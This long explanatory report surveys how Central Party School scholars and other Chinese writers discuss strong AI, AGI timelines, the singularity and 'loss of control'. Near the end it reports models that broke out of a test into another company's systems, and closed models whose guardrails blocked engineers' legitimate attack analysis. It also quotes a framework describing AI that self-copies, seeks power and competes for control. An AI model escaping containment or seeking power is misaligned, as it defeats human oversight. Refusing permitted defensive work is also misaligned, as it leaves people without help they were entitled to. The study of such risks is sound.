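# Central Party School scholars on strong AI, loss of control and AI governance

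## The Central Party School, its newspaper and its journals

The Central Party School in Beijing is the highest training institution of the Chinese Communist Party (CCP). Senior officials study there during their careers, and its professors do research and advise the Party leadership. The school publishes a newspaper, Study Times (学习时报), and several journals. Some of its scholars have written about whether artificial intelligence could match or surpass people, when that might happen, whether people could keep control of such systems, and which laws and institutions would be needed.

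Four terms recur in that writing. Strong AI (强人工智能) is AI with the full range of human intelligence, though Chinese authors disagree about whether it must also be conscious. General AI (通用人工智能, often shortened to AGI) can do many kinds of intellectual work rather than a single task. Superintelligence (超级智能) would far exceed the best humans in nearly every intellectual field. The technological singularity (技术奇点) is a hypothetical point after which machines improve themselves so fast that people can no longer foresee or steer the result.

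### The school and the officials it trains

The Party founded the school in 1933 in Ruijin, then the center of a Communist base area in southern China. It closed the school during the Cultural Revolution and reopened it in 1977. The school's president has usually been someone near the top of the Party. Mao Zedong, Hu Jintao and Xi Jinping all held the post, Xi from 2007 to 2012. Cai Qi, a member of the Politburo Standing Committee, the Party's top leadership body, has been president since June 2026. He presented certificates to that spring's graduates, according to *CPC Party school holds spring semester graduation ceremony* (2026), a report by the state news agency Xinhua.

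In March 2018 the Party merged the National Academy of Governance, which trained government officials, into the school. The school kept the academy's name as a second name, so Chinese sources usually write "Central Party School (National Academy of Governance)". The merger was part of a wider reorganization. The CCP Central Committee's *Plan for Deepening the Reform of Party and State Agencies* (2018) called for mergers or joint offices wherever Party and government bodies had similar duties.

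The Party's regulations on its schools, revised in August 2025, set out who studies at the central school and for how long (China Youth Daily, 2025). Officials whom the central leadership manages directly, and those at the level of department or bureau chief, generally take refresher courses of at least two months. County Party secretaries attend for at least three weeks, and younger and middle-aged officials take a separate course of at least four months. The school also holds seminars of three to five days on particular leadership decisions. Xi opened a study session there for provincial and ministerial chiefs on 20 January 2026, according to Cao (2026), *Good start for five-year plan stressed*.

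The regulations require the central, provincial and city Party schools to spend at least 70% of class hours on Party theory and "Party character", meaning loyalty, discipline and conviction. The remaining time includes training in the skills officials need for their work, and the regulations list preventing and defusing risks as one of those skills. A lecture on the dangers of AI would fit most naturally into this training.

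The school's courses can also reach people far from Beijing. For one four-day course, 212 village leaders came to the capital and tens of thousands of others watched by video link from provincial and county Party schools, according to the South China Morning Post's *Beijing tightens control over rural China with training campaign*.

Research is the school's other main function. In 2015 the leadership chose the school as one of the first institutions in a program of national think tanks. The 2025 regulations require Party schools to study "major theoretical and practical questions", report on trends in ideas and offer policy proposals, and they encourage both staff and visiting officials to take part. They also require researchers to observe the Party's "political discipline" and call for teachers to be both loyal to Marxism and bold in developing theory. They do not specify how much boldness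 the school will tolerate on a subject like superintelligence.

### Study Times and the journals

Study Times first appeared on 17 September 1999 and now comes out every Monday, Wednesday and Friday. Its readers are mainly officials. CSIS, a Washington research institute that translates Chinese policy writing, describes the newspaper's focus as "authoritative analysis of Party directives and major theoretical and practical issues for cadres" (Party and government officials). Its articles are usually short and argue for a position, with few of the formal features of a research paper.

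The school's journals have more room than its newspaper. Its academic journal, the *Journal of the Party School of the Central Committee of the CPC (Chinese Academy of Governance)*, publishes research articles in philosophy, politics, law and economics. *China Party and Government Cadres Forum* (中国党政干部论坛) is a magazine for working officials, and *Administration Reform* (行政管理改革) covers public administration. An argument about machine consciousness would best suit the academic journal, while a proposal for a new regulator could appear in any of the three.

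None of these publications is independent. The regulations call Party schools an important front line of the Party's ideological work and require them to use books, newspapers and new media to speak "actively" and "correctly". Study Times once had a reputation for open-mindedness, which faded in the 2010s. In 2013 one of its editors, Deng Yuwen, lost his post after writing in the *Financial Times* that China should abandon North Korea.

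### Four kinds of author

Study Times publishes writers from outside the Central Party School, and the school's scholars can publish anywhere. Identifying their work therefore requires checking what post the author of each text held when it appeared.

School faculty are the teachers and researchers whom the central school employs. Their articles come closest to what senior officials are taught, though a professor may publish an argument that never enters a course. The school also takes on serving officials and outside experts as part-time teachers, so a teacher's main job may be elsewhere.

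The school's students, who do not speak for its faculty, include both people working toward a master's degree or doctorate and officials attending a course. A doctoral student writing on the philosophy of AI is training to be an academic, while a bureau chief on a four-month course brings the outlook of a ministry or a province.

Local Party schools have names similar to the central school's, so their staff are easily mistaken for its scholars. China has roughly 3,000 local schools, in provinces, cities and counties. The regulations put each one under the Party committee at its level, which appoints the school's governing council. The central school guides the local schools in matters such as courses, textbooks and research, but it does not employ their lecturers. An article by a lecturer at a provincial Party school is therefore evidence about the wider system and only indirectly about the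 school in Beijing.

Study Times also publishes contributors from other institutions. On 25 May 2026, its front page included *Constructing China's Autonomous Knowledge System in the Era of Artificial Intelligence* (Zhang, 2026), an essay on AI and the social sciences. The byline identifies Zhang Donggang as Party secretary of Renmin University of China, a leading university in Beijing. Zhang calls AI a form of "general intellect", Marx's phrase for the shared knowledge that a society uses in production, and argues that it will change what scholars study, how they produce knowledge and how institutions judge their work. For example, AI can search literatures for new questions and help to assess research, which could weaken the habit of judging an article by the journal that published it.

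Zhang warns that researchers may rely on algorithms until they stop thinking for themselves, that machine-written text may erode originality, and that institutions with better technology may pull further ahead of the rest. Zhang asks that AI's contribution to scholarship proceed securely and under control because of these concerns about academic standards and the direction of Chinese thought. "Control" in a Study Times article on AI therefore need not mean keeping machines under human command.

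Another article, by Li Chunyan, treats AI as a matter of propaganda. The South China Morning Post describes it in *Beijing must harness AI to boost China's image on the 'global stage'*. Li urged propaganda officials to pay attention to what ChatGPT was producing. Li thought foreign media were already good at using AI to lead international discussion, and that Chinese media should learn to use it to choose their audiences abroad and improve their message. Li also wanted editors to check content more closely to make up for "value defects" in machine-generated text. The risks in this article are that AI will convey the wrong opinions or that rivals will use it better.

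The South China Morning Post names Li but does not give Li's position. Li may teach at the school or work elsewhere, so the article is evidence of what Study Times prints but cannot count as the work of a school scholar.

### The official language on AI

The leadership has largely set the vocabulary that School authors use to write about AI. Most of the current wording comes from a Politburo meeting in April 2025 and a speech by Xi in July 2026.

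The Politburo, a body of about two dozen senior leaders, holds a "collective study session" roughly every six weeks, at which an expert usually lectures and Xi then speaks. The session of 25 April 2025 was the second on AI, after one in October 2018. Zheng Nanning, a professor at Xi'an Jiaotong University, gave the lecture. The main public record is *At the 20th Collective Study Session of the CCP Central Committee Politburo* (2025), a summary by the state news agency Xinhua. Most of it is about developing AI, including advanced chips, basic software, data, talent and the use of AI in industry. In one paragraph, Xi says that AI brings "unprecedented risks and challenges" and that China should speed up work on laws and ethical rules and build systems for monitoring the technology, warning of risks and responding to emergencies.

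The summary uses "controllable" in two ways. Xi asked for chips and software that are self-reliant and controllable (自主可控), meaning that they do not depend on foreign suppliers. He also asked for AI that is safe, reliable and controllable, where the word refers to how the technology behaves.

Specialists drew different conclusions from this short text. In *Xi's Message to the Politburo on AI*, a forum run by DigiChina, a Stanford University project on Chinese technology policy, Helen Toner of Georgetown University noted that the summary does not mention large language models, AGI or superintelligence. Scott Singer of the Carnegie Endowment called the passage on risk Xi's most direct acknowledgment of AI safety concerns up to then. Gabriel Wagner and Jason Zhou of Concordia AI, a Beijing-based consultancy on AI safety, agreed that "unprecedented" was new. They added that Xi had named no particular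 risk, and that the session had plausibly discussed the most serious risks, though this was unconfirmed. Theirs is the most careful reading, because "unprecedented" shows that concern had risen but not what it was about.

Xi went further on 17 July 2026, when he opened the World AI Conference in Shanghai. *China's Xi Jinping calls for AI development cooperation* (Vaid, 2026) notes that it was his first appearance there in person. In his speech, *Joining Hands to Build a Just and Equitable System For Global AI* (Xi, 2026), he said that AI should be "a trusted tool for humanity" and that governments should "ensure that AI is always under human control". The speech repeats the 2025 list of laws, monitoring, early warning and emergency response almost item for item. Near the end, Xi asked governments to "constantly refine measures to forestall loss of control", a phrase that does not appear in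 the summary of the Politburo session.

Xi did not define 失控, the Chinese word for loss of control, which writers on AI safety also use for a system that people can no longer direct, correct or stop. Two days later, four Xinhua reporters explained the passage in a commentary, *强化风险意识 确保安全可控* ("Strengthen risk awareness, ensure safety and controllability") (Wei, Zhou and colleagues, 2026). They wrote of preventing AI from getting out of control and turning against human well-being, but the dangers they described in detail were biased algorithms, "information cocoons" that narrow what people see, and the misuse of data. They also quoted Xi's call for a solid 安全底线 (safety floor), a minimum level of safety that must hold even in the worst case, but did not say what the worst case would be.

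The two texts also had different audiences. The leadership uses study sessions to tell Chinese officials what it wants from them. In the Shanghai speech, Xi was also addressing foreign governments. He offered developing countries 5,000 training places and criticized states that stretch the idea of national security to cover AI. The promise of human control was part of China's case for its own approach to global AI governance. The promise may still be sincere, but its role in that case is a reason to look at how officials and scholars use the phrase at home.

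### What a signed article can show

Foreign readers often treat an article in Study Times as a statement by the Party. Massimo Introvigne, an Italian sociologist of religion, compared Zhang's essay with a papal encyclical on AI. He wrote that a long theoretical essay in the paper "is always a signal" that the Party is setting out an ideological line, and in much of the comparison he treats Zhang's words as the Party's own.

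This is partly right, because Zhang is a senior Party official and university leader, the essay ran on the front page, and its main theme was already policy. The 2025 regulations instruct Party schools to help build China's own "autonomous knowledge system" in philosophy and the social sciences. But the regulations do not contain Zhang's list of dangers or claims about how AI will change the grading of research. Those are Zhang's elaboration of an official slogan, and they may be no more than that.

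The school's past gives another reason for caution. In 2008 a group of its researchers published a plan for political reform that included freedom of the press. The plan proved a very poor guide to the leadership's intentions.

A signed article is good evidence of what editors at a Party institution consider fit to print. If the author teaches at the school, it is also fair evidence of ideas that may be taught to officials, although a syllabus or a lecture would be better evidence. The article cannot establish what the leadership believes, whether any leader has read it, or how many of the author's colleagues agree. Party scholars give much of their advice to leaders in internal reports, which outsiders seldom see and which may be franker or less interesting than the published work.

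Passages that go beyond official wording are the best guide to a scholar's own thinking and to how much of it the school's publications will print. These include passages that give a date for strong AI, describe how people might lose control of a system or propose a particular institution. A statement that AI must be safe and controllable reveals very little, because the phrase has been in official use since at least 2018.

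A work counts as a school author's only if the author held a post or studied at the central school when it appeared and the place of publication is certain. Few writings on advanced AI meet both conditions. The two Study Times articles described above do not, because Zhang works at Renmin University and Li's post is unknown. With so few texts, one professor's opinion can be mistaken for a widely shared view, and a view's absence from the published record is weak evidence that nobody at the school holds it.

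## Whether and when these writers expect machines to match or surpass people

No author confirmed to be at the Central Party School is known to have argued at length about whether strong AI is possible, or to have named a year when it might arrive. He Zhe, a professor at the school, has written essays on AI, but they are mainly about how people might lose control of it. The lack of writing on whether strong AI is possible does not necessarily mean the school's scholars doubt it, since they may leave the subject to engineers and philosophers at other institutions.

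*Unswervingly Exploring China's Path to General AI* (Guangming Online, 2026), a page from August that summarizes several recent articles on theory and policy, gives some idea of that division of labor. Tang Jie, a computer scientist at Tsinghua University, wrote the article on general AI. The school author in the selection was You Zhibin, deputy head of the school's Institute of Emergency Management, who had written in Study Times about preventing emergencies. The summary of You's article lists natural disasters, accidents and public health crises but does not mention AI.

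The participants in the Chinese debate about whether machines can match people are chiefly Marxist philosophers, computer scientists and contributors to Party journals. None of them counts as a Central Party School author, because most work at universities and a few give no post that can be checked. But a scholar at the school who took up the question would use their vocabulary and have to answer their arguments.

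### What "strong AI" and "general AI" mean

Chinese writers use 强人工智能 (strong AI) to mean at least two things. One is a machine that can do whatever people can do. Another is a machine with a mind, which is roughly what the American philosopher John Searle meant when he introduced the English term in 1980.

AlphaGo, the Google DeepMind program that beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in March 2016, shows how much the two meanings differ. *How "Strong AI" Will Change the World* (2016), an essay on the website of the magazine *People's Tribune*, classed AlphaGo as a tool and as "weak AI". The essay accepted that weak AI might well pass the Turing test, in which a machine tries to pass for human in conversation with a judge, but passing would have no bearing on whether it had intentionality (thoughts that are about something) or felt experience. On this usage, a system that outperformed every human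 at every task would still be weak AI if it felt nothing.

Engineers tend to use 强人工智能 to mean artificial general intelligence rather than a conscious machine. Liu Yuqing, Zhang Yuhuai, Duan Peiqi and colleagues (2021) wrote about its dangers in a Chinese engineering journal, under the English title *Technical Countermeasures for Security Risks of Artificial General Intelligence*, and their Chinese abstract has "AGI" in brackets after the term. Their co-authors included Huang Tiejun, who has headed the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, and Gao Wen, who had lectured to the Politburo at its first study session on AI in 2018. No single translation of the term works everywhere, because "strong AI" makes such engineers sound like philosophers of mind, and "AGI" hides the cases where an author does mean consciousness. The 2021 paper involves both meanings, since one of the dangers it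 names is that a machine's "autonomous consciousness" might prove uncontrollable.

Zeng Yi and Sun Kang defined their terms in advance for *Whether We Can and Should Develop Strong AI*, a survey of Chinese opinion. They defined general AI as AI that reaches the human level in all respects and can complete every task that people can. They defined superintelligence as general AI that has surpassed people in all respects, and strong AI as the two together. None of these definitions includes consciousness.

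Liu Wei of Beijing University of Posts and Telecommunications defines general AI more strictly than Zeng and Sun do. In *The Practical Predicament of General AI* (Liu Wei, 2024), an article in a philosophy journal, Liu writes that general AI must handle an unlimited range of tasks, discover tasks for itself in its situation, and act from its own values instead of being driven by data. A machine that did every human job on request would meet Zeng and Sun's definition but not Liu's.

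The word 通用 is also ambiguous, because it can mean either "general" or "general-purpose". Foreign analysts disagreed over how to read it in 2025 and 2026. Matthew Johnson, writing for the Jamestown Foundation, a Washington research institute, argued in October 2025 that AGI had "quietly become central" to Beijing's strategy. According to *PLA Daily translation reflections on warfare brought by AGI*, a post on the forum LessWrong, Johnson relied heavily on policy documents that contain 通用人工智能 and did not deal properly with its double meaning. The post contrasts Johnson with Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who had pointed out the ambiguity, and Kyle Chan of RAND, who found that Chinese policy documents seldom refer to AGI. Ó hÉigeartaigh admitted that he had no view into China's defense sector, so their reading is also incomplete.

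Even within a single text, it can be hard to tell whether "general AI" means a future technology or today's large models. In his article, Tang Jie calls general AI the commanding heights of future industry and says that China still trails the world leaders. He wants the state to back exploration of technical "no-man's-land" and changes that reach "the essence of intelligence". This sounds like a goal still to be reached. But Tang also wants general AI to be combined with key industries and scientific research, which a government can do with the large models it already has. A reader has to judge the meaning sentence by sentence, and the most useful clue is whether the writer treats general AI as already existing.

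### The argument that AI is only a tool

The tool argument starts from the view that full intelligence requires consciousness, purposes of one's own, and what Marxists call social practice, a life of working and dealing with other people. On this view, machines have none of these, so they cannot be subjects (主体), meaning beings that act on the world knowingly and can answer for what they do. And because only a subject can dominate anyone, machines cannot dominate people.

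Writers usually give only parts of this chain. In *Let Technology Forever Be a Tool for People* (Wen, 2026), an essay in the Party's theoretical journal *Qiushi*, Wen Ping writes that AI remains "materialized labor" and an extension of human intelligence, however subtle the algorithms and however large the computing clusters. Yang Jianlei had used almost the same sentence a month earlier in *As AI Grows Stronger, What Do We Need More?* (2026). Wording that Party journals share in this way is close to a formula, so a school author who repeated it would reveal little about their own opinion.

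Two university Marxists develop the argument further. Yuan Wei of Sun Yat-sen University holds that the benefits and risks of AI all come from how people use it, and that a society's mode of production ultimately determines how they use it. On this view, the title question of *Is Artificial Intelligence to Rule or Serve Human Beings?* (Yuan) is about capitalism and socialism. Wang Shuixing of Jiangxi Normal University agrees, more enthusiastically. *AI and the "New Confirmation" of Marx's Human Essence* (Wang Shuixing, 2022) argues that AI can take over ordinary human labor but cannot replace human beings, and that it will end wage labor and the capitalist class that lives off it.

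How much of this holds up?

The claim that full intelligence requires consciousness and purposes depends largely on how intelligence is defined. Liu Wei includes a machine having its own values in the definition of general AI, so a machine without them fails by definition. Liu Wei also argues empirically, using a play on words, that present systems only do 计算 (formal computation in closed settings), whereas people are capable of 算计 (the same two characters reversed), which means scheming or planning with an intention in an open world. That described a Go program fairly, but it fits the AI agents of 2026 much less well, since companies now use them for long tasks on the open internet, where nobody has listed the possible moves beforehand. Liu Wei could reply that the agents do not intend anything, but that reply again depends on the definition.

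Whether machines can be conscious is an open question in philosophy. Writing in *Qiushi*, the philosopher Zhou Guoping leans toward the view that only particular biological structures can produce consciousness (*In the Age of AI, Human Powers of Mind Are More Precious*, 2026). Wang Xiaoyang and Ma Xun of Xiamen University take the opposite side in *From a Homo-intelligence Society to a Hetero-intelligence Society*. They draw on functionalism, the theory that a mental state is defined by what it does rather than what it is made of, and on the related idea that different materials can realize the same state. On this view, if pain is whatever plays the role of pain in a creature's life, a silicon machine could in principle feel it.

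Wang and Ma say that general AI, with ChatGPT as their example, is impossible in principle, but they accept that superintelligence is possible. They picture superintelligence as a different kind of intelligence, which could exceed ours without copying it. Much of their paper is about how people and such machines might live together.

Tang Shiqi, dean of international studies at Peking University, contributed to *Answering the Questions of the AI Era* (2026), published in *Qunzhong*, a journal of the Jiangsu provincial Party committee. Tang goes further than either side, saying flatly that AI already reasons more rigorously than the best human brain. Tang thinks AI still lacks intuition, morality, feeling and taste, but is more cautious than either side about whether it always will, and leaves that question open. If human thoughts and feelings are chemical reactions and nerve signals, Tang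 argues, machines should be able to have them too. Tang sees two ways this could be wrong: having a body might make human thinking different in kind, or the mind might involve some factor that reason has never identified.

Purposes are easier to build into machines than feelings are. Liu Yuqing and colleagues recommend assessing a strong AI's motivation as well as its abilities and behavior, and they want developers to select its motives and give it human values. A defender of the tool argument would answer that an installed purpose is not the machine's own. That may be true, and it matters for praising or blaming the machine, but it matters much less to people who are in the way of what the machine is doing.

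The 2024 article *基于ChatGPT的人工智能奇点论反思* ("Reflections on the AI singularity thesis in light of ChatGPT") makes the fullest argument based on social practice. It argues that people who expect machines to overtake humans treat data as experience and algorithms as consciousness. They therefore leave out the social and historical content of human intelligence, and mistake automatic operation for autonomy. Tang Shiqi offers a partial answer, which is that AI learned from the written record of human civilization and so absorbed some of that social content secondhand. Tang fears that this includes the record of deceit and war.

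The next step, that machines cannot be subjects, is strongest on responsibility. In *Knowledge Production Must Not Fall into the Hands of Machines* (Zhang Baoming, 2026), an essay from *Guangming Daily*, Zhang argues that a doctor must sign and stand behind an AI's diagnosis, however accurate it is, because an AI feels no remorse for a wrong answer and nobody can effectively hold it to account. This is a good reason for law and medicine to require a human signature. But it is a rule about who should answer for a decision, and a machine can still greatly influence decisions that somebody else answers for.

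The argument fails at its last step, from "machines are not subjects" to "machines cannot dominate people". A Go program defeats its opponent without wanting to win, and a system that is good at planning could likewise pursue a goal and work around the people trying to stop it without feeling anything. Whether people can control a system depends on its competence and its goal. Of the three sources of danger that Liu Yuqing and colleagues name, only uncontrollable "autonomous consciousness" requires a conscious machine. The other two are models that nobody can interpret and unreliable algorithms or hardware.

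The *People's Tribune* essay replies that machines as they then existed would not get out of control, or that if they did, it would be in the way that aircraft, high-speed trains, dams and nuclear plants do. The comparison is sensible for tools that cannot plan, and it implies that even these can kill a great many people. It fails for a machine that can plan, because such a machine could work around attempts to fix it.

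Wen Ping reaches a similar conclusion by a different argument. When AI decides how information, resources and opportunities are distributed, and the public can neither understand nor challenge it, Wen argues, people are no longer the masters of technology and become data points in an experiment. In this account, people lose control even though AI is still only a tool. The essay's title calls for technology to be a tool *forever*, and Xi's sentence about "a trusted tool for humanity" in Shanghai in July 2026 likewise said what AI should be. Such demands make sense only if AI could become something else, so when a text calls AI a tool, it matters whether the author is describing AI or saying what it should be.

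### Original discovery

Many of the same writers think creativity separates people from machines. Zhang Baoming says that only people can make a discovery "from 0 to 1", or starting from nothing, because AI cannot raise questions about the unknown by itself and only rearranges what people have already found. Zhang cites an experiment in which researchers had a generative AI act as the scientist in a computer-assisted genetics laboratory and attempt a discovery of Nobel Prize standard. The AI failed to produce truly original hypotheses and had no flash of insight when results looked odd.

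Following the historian Peter Burke, Zhang compares information to raw food and knowledge to cooked food. In his view, AI supplies raw candidates, and people do the more important work of understanding and checking them. He also says that we trust a conclusion because we can inspect the process that established it, such as the chain of observation and calculation from Copernicus to a school textbook, and that the output of a "black box" has no such chain behind it.

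One failed experiment is weak evidence for a claim about all machines, because it shows only what one system could do in one laboratory, and a later system might do better. Yang Jianlei also calls AI a tool but, unlike Zhang, credits it with an early ability to make scientific discoveries.

The black box objection conflates how someone arrived at an idea with how others can check it. Nobody can fully inspect how a scientist reached an insight either. If an AI proposes a mathematical proof or a hypothesis about a gene, people can judge it by checking the proof line by line or running the experiment.

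Zhang left the checking to people, so could accept much of this. The point about questions is harder to answer, because a machine that solves a problem somebody has set for it has not decided for itself what is worth knowing.

Zhou Guoping's claim is the hardest to refute because he says only that AI cannot produce revolutions on the scale of Newton's or Einstein's, and no lesser discovery would disprove that. But nearly all scientists fail that standard too, so a machine could fall short of it and still match or surpass almost every working researcher. Tang Shiqi's more modest claim, that AI's creativity is for now far behind people's, can at least be tested. Tang also expects that research that once took years may take days or even hours when a person with good judgment guides the AI.

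### The singularity

The argument for a technological singularity does not depend on machines being conscious either. If AI becomes as good as its makers at designing AI, it can help design a better system, which is better at designing the next one, and so on. If each round also takes less time than the last, progress speeds up until people can no longer follow it or usefully forecast what comes next.

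Whether a singularity occurs depends on how long each round of improvement takes. If the first round takes two years and each later round takes half as long as the one before, infinitely many rounds fit into four years, because 2 + 1 + ½ + ¼ and so on adds up to 4. If every round takes two years, improvement continues at a steady pace and there is no singularity. If each improvement is harder to find than the last, progress may slow down even though machines are doing the work. Disagreements about the singularity are often about which of these cases is realistic.

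In early 2015, a translation of a long blog post on superintelligence by the American writer Tim Urban spread on the messaging app WeChat and introduced many Chinese readers to the idea. The post compared the birth of a superintelligence to the arrival of an all-powerful god, and asked whether the god would be kind. Wang Weilian, an AI researcher at Carnegie Mellon University, replied in a Chinese computing magazine with *Singularity Theory* (2015). He complained that the post's charts were hand-drawn with no data behind them, and asked whether the theory was science or junk. He defined the singularity as the moment when machines attain strong AI, become more intelligent than people and cause an enormous shock to society. This definition doesn't include self-improvement, so a Chinese author who rejects "the singularity" may be rejecting strong AI in general, or only a sudden takeoff.

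The 2024 article on the singularity objects to the theory's worldview. It says supporters assume that "the world is number" and that "man is a machine", and so infer from computing power that machines will soon overtake people. This is a fair criticism of equating computing power with intelligence, but it mostly doesn't address the argument about self-improvement, which only requires machines to become good at one kind of work, AI research. The article also says that the fear of mass unemployment overlooks how capital steers technology, which may well be right but is a separate question from whether machines will surpass people.

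Wang Shuixing calls the singularity, the end of humanity and a "useless class" of people without work "counterfactual" risks, and says AI's benefits deserve more attention. Wang may mean that the facts contradict these risks, or only that they have not happened, which would not distinguish them from other risks that have yet to occur.

*从 AGI 到 ASI* (2026) ("From AGI to superintelligence"), a ShanghaiTech University discussion note that draws on research by a DeepMind team, says a single sudden explosion of intelligence is unlikely. A series of scientific and technical advances driven by AI systems themselves, with continuing social upheaval, is more probable. Computing power and better algorithms speed this process, while data shortages, energy limits and difficulties with abstract thought slow it. The note calls any forecast extremely uncertain. The gradual singularity it describes still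 ends in superintelligence, and a government would have little reason to find that reassuring.

In *Reflections on the Continuum Theory of Artificial Intelligence and an Ontological Analysis* (2025), Yang Qingfeng of Fudan University questions what he says is the common view, that narrow AI, general AI and superintelligence are stages on a continuous line. He compares AI instead to a rock full of cracks that have not yet broken through. It might split, for example, between tool and agent, or between one system and many acting together. If Yang is right, one cannot predict the date of superintelligence by extrapolating from recent progress. Superintelligence might never come by this route, or a breakthrough might come sooner than the trend suggests.

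A Marxist framework does not oblige a writer to be skeptical either. In an unofficial English translation, Chen's *Artificial Intelligence and the Realization of General Intelligence* starts from Xi's remarks to the Politburo in April 2025, then turns to Marx and describes the singularity of general AI as drawing near. It is unclear what post Chen holds, so the essay cannot be counted as the work of a Party School author.

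### Dates and stages

School authors give no dates for when machines will match or surpass people. The dates that circulate in the Chinese debate come mostly from abroad. Wang Weilian quotes the American novelist Vernor Vinge, who wrote in 1993 that the technology for superhuman AI would exist within 30 years, a deadline that passed in 2023. Wang and Ma cite 2045, the year in which the American futurist Ray Kurzweil expects the singularity. Tang Jie sets out what the state should do to advance general AI but gives no timetable, and Yang Qingfeng's cracks are not sequential stages.

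According to issue 24 of the newsletter AI Safety in China, a major state-affiliated think tank acknowledged that general AI might bring a loss of control, but gave this risk a medium-to-low priority because it was unlikely in the near term. The think tank's judgment has no year attached. Expected dates matter to officials because a body that thought strong AI was close would have had to rank the danger higher.

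Zeng and Sun's survey is the best evidence of how Chinese researchers once saw the timing. They published it in 2023, but collected the answers from 18 May to 14 July 2021, more than a year before ChatGPT. They distributed the questionnaire publicly and through WeChat, and received 1,032 usable replies. About 29% came from AI scholars and developers, 27% from people in other natural sciences, 5% from scholars in the humanities and social sciences, and most of the rest from people in other occupations. Respondents chose to take part, so the results do not represent China, or even Chinese AI researchers. The results also do not separate out the views of anyone at a Party school.

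More than 76% of the AI researchers and developers thought strong AI was achievable, and the other groups answered similarly. Those who disagreed gave reasons close to the tool argument, saying that consciousness and emotion are essential and that technology cannot produce them. Of all respondents, 77% wanted strong AI developed and 68% believed it would endanger human existence, so many must have held both views.

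Asked when strong AI would arrive, respondents most often chose 2050, followed by "after 2120". Zeng and Sun report that about 89% chose "after 2120" or an earlier date. They compare this with a foreign survey in which the 90% mark for AI experts fell around 2109, and conclude that Chinese respondents expected strong AI somewhat later. The comparison is weaker than it looks because "after 2120" has no upper limit. The 89% therefore includes everyone who gave any date, and mainly shows that few people answered "never". AI specialists and other natural scientists were more likely to say "never" than people in the humanities, although AI specialists were also among the most eager to see strong AI built.

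The survey included 63 people with honors from Chinese computing and AI bodies. They were asked how advanced autonomous AI, meaning AI that can adapt to challenges from its surroundings, would be by 2030. Only about 5% of them said it would reach the human level, while about 21% said it would get no further than the level of a fruit fly and 16% said a rat. Few of them would be likely to give the same answers in 2026. By then, Zeng was treating superintelligence as a matter for present policy. In *Superintelligence development* (2026), a February interview in China Daily subtitled "Better slow than sorry", he discussed its possible effects and the case for putting safety first.

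## What they mean by losing control of AI

Xi left 失控 (loss of control) undefined in his Shanghai speech, and Chinese specialists had not settled on a definition either. Li Qiang, who directs the Military Law Institute at the China University of Political Science and Law, wrote the entry on the term for *Glossary Research on Artificial Intelligence Risks (Part II)*. The Center for International Security and Strategy (CISS) at Tsinghua University published it on 20 January 2026. Li found no definition in the Chinese literature on AI and had to write one.

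Li starts with the everyday meaning of control, which is being in charge of something and keeping it within bounds. This requires knowing accurately what the thing is doing and being able to correct it along the way. Li points out that losing control can mean either that a system stops working according to the rules or to people's wishes, or that people lose the ability to manage it. Li proposes a definition that covers both: an AI system is out of control when it does not work toward the goals people intended, or when people cannot effectively supervise its operation and intervene.

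Either problem can occur without the other. If a chatbot invents a court case, it has failed to do what its makers intended, but a lawyer can catch the error and the company can withdraw the chatbot. A tax office might rely for years on software that works as intended, until nobody on the staff can do the work without it or tell whether its results are right. Li's definition counts both cases as loss of control, which makes it very broad, since almost any wrong answer from a chatbot would qualify. Most people fear the two problems together, in a system that is doing something nobody wants and that nobody can stop.

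A diagram in the entry relates the level of control to the level of risk, which suggests that Li sees control as a matter of degree. But the definition has no threshold, so an official could not use it to decide how much control is enough.

Li also suggests applying to AI two tests from international law that courts use to decide whether a state is responsible for an armed group's actions. A state has "overall control" of a group if it funds, trains, equips or supports the group and helps organize, coordinate or plan its military actions. "Effective control" is stricter and requires proof that the state ordered the particular acts. Li would replace the armed group with "the AI system" in both tests. The analogy suits questions of blame. A company that trains a model, supplies its computers and sets its tasks would probably have overall control, and a court could hold it responsible for damage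 even if it had no means of stopping the model. Neither test establishes whether the company has those means, which someone trying to prevent the damage would need to know.

Li takes a description of loss of control from the *AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0*, the 2025 edition of guidance from China's national committee on cybersecurity standards. The framework does not rule out a sudden leap in the intelligence of future AI, which might then acquire outside resources, copy itself, become self-aware, seek power and compete with people for control. Engineers can test whether a system can copy itself, but they have no accepted test for self-awareness.

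### Control of the machine and control of the supply

In official usage, "safe and controllable" (安全可控) refers to how AI behaves and "self-reliant and controllable" (自主可控) to who supplies it.

Yang Jianlei's essay *As AI Grows Stronger, What Do We Need More?*, which also contains a version of the tool argument, is about the supply of AI technology. Yang writes that China still depends on others for high-end training chips, and that foreign technology giants dominate the main frameworks, the software toolkits programmers use to build models. Yang wants China to hold a floor (底线) in core technology to guarantee self-reliance. Xi used the same word for the safety floor. Yang also asks for computing infrastructure that is 安全自主可控 (safe, self-reliant and controllable), but it is unclear from the phrase whether "safe" means safe from sanctions or from accidents.

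Zhang Hongshi, who heads the Guangxi Academy of Social Sciences, wrote about the behavior of AI in *加快构建安全可控的人工智能发展体系* ("Speed up the building of a safe and controllable system for AI development"), published in the *People's Daily* on 1 December 2026. Zhang gives four conditions for AI to be "safe and controllable": people can prevent the risks, control the technology, trace responsibility and supervise effectively. For high-risk systems, Zhang wants close monitoring, records that auditors can check, and a person who can step in as a last resort. None of this depends on where the chips come from. The definition is partly circular, because controllable technology is one of the conditions. The other three are mainly about the organizations around the machine.

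A country could design its own chips, write its own frameworks and train its own models, and still be unable to predict or stop what the models do. Something similar happened to OpenAI in July 2026, when models it had built itself broke out of a test and into another company's systems. Conversely, a ministry could run a foreign model on an isolated computer with very few permissions and control its behavior well, yet lose access to the next version overnight.

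The July incident also gave a Chinese commentator an argument for self-reliance. Meng Fanzhe wrote in the *People's Daily* comment *驾驭好人工智能这匹千里马* (2026) ("Mastering AI, the horse that runs a thousand li") that guardrails stopped several closed models from helping engineers at the victim, Hugging Face, analyze the attack. The engineers finished the work with GLM-5.2, a Chinese open model that they ran on their own machines. Meng concludes that open models can strengthen security. This is a fair point about supply, since no outside company could restrict what the engineers did with GLM-5.2. That independence makes open models attractive to a state that wants to be self-reliant, but it can also make their use harder to control, because no outside company could withdraw the model from somebody who used it for an attack.

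Because of this double meaning, a school author who asks for "controllable" AI may be thinking mainly about American export controls. The author usually means control over supply if the sentence goes on to mention chips, frameworks and key components, and control over the AI's behavior if it goes on to mention monitoring, permissions and emergency response.

### Accidents and misuse

Chinese writers describe four main ways people could lose control of AI. A system might malfunction, someone might misuse it, people might gradually hand their decisions over to it, or it might act against their instructions.

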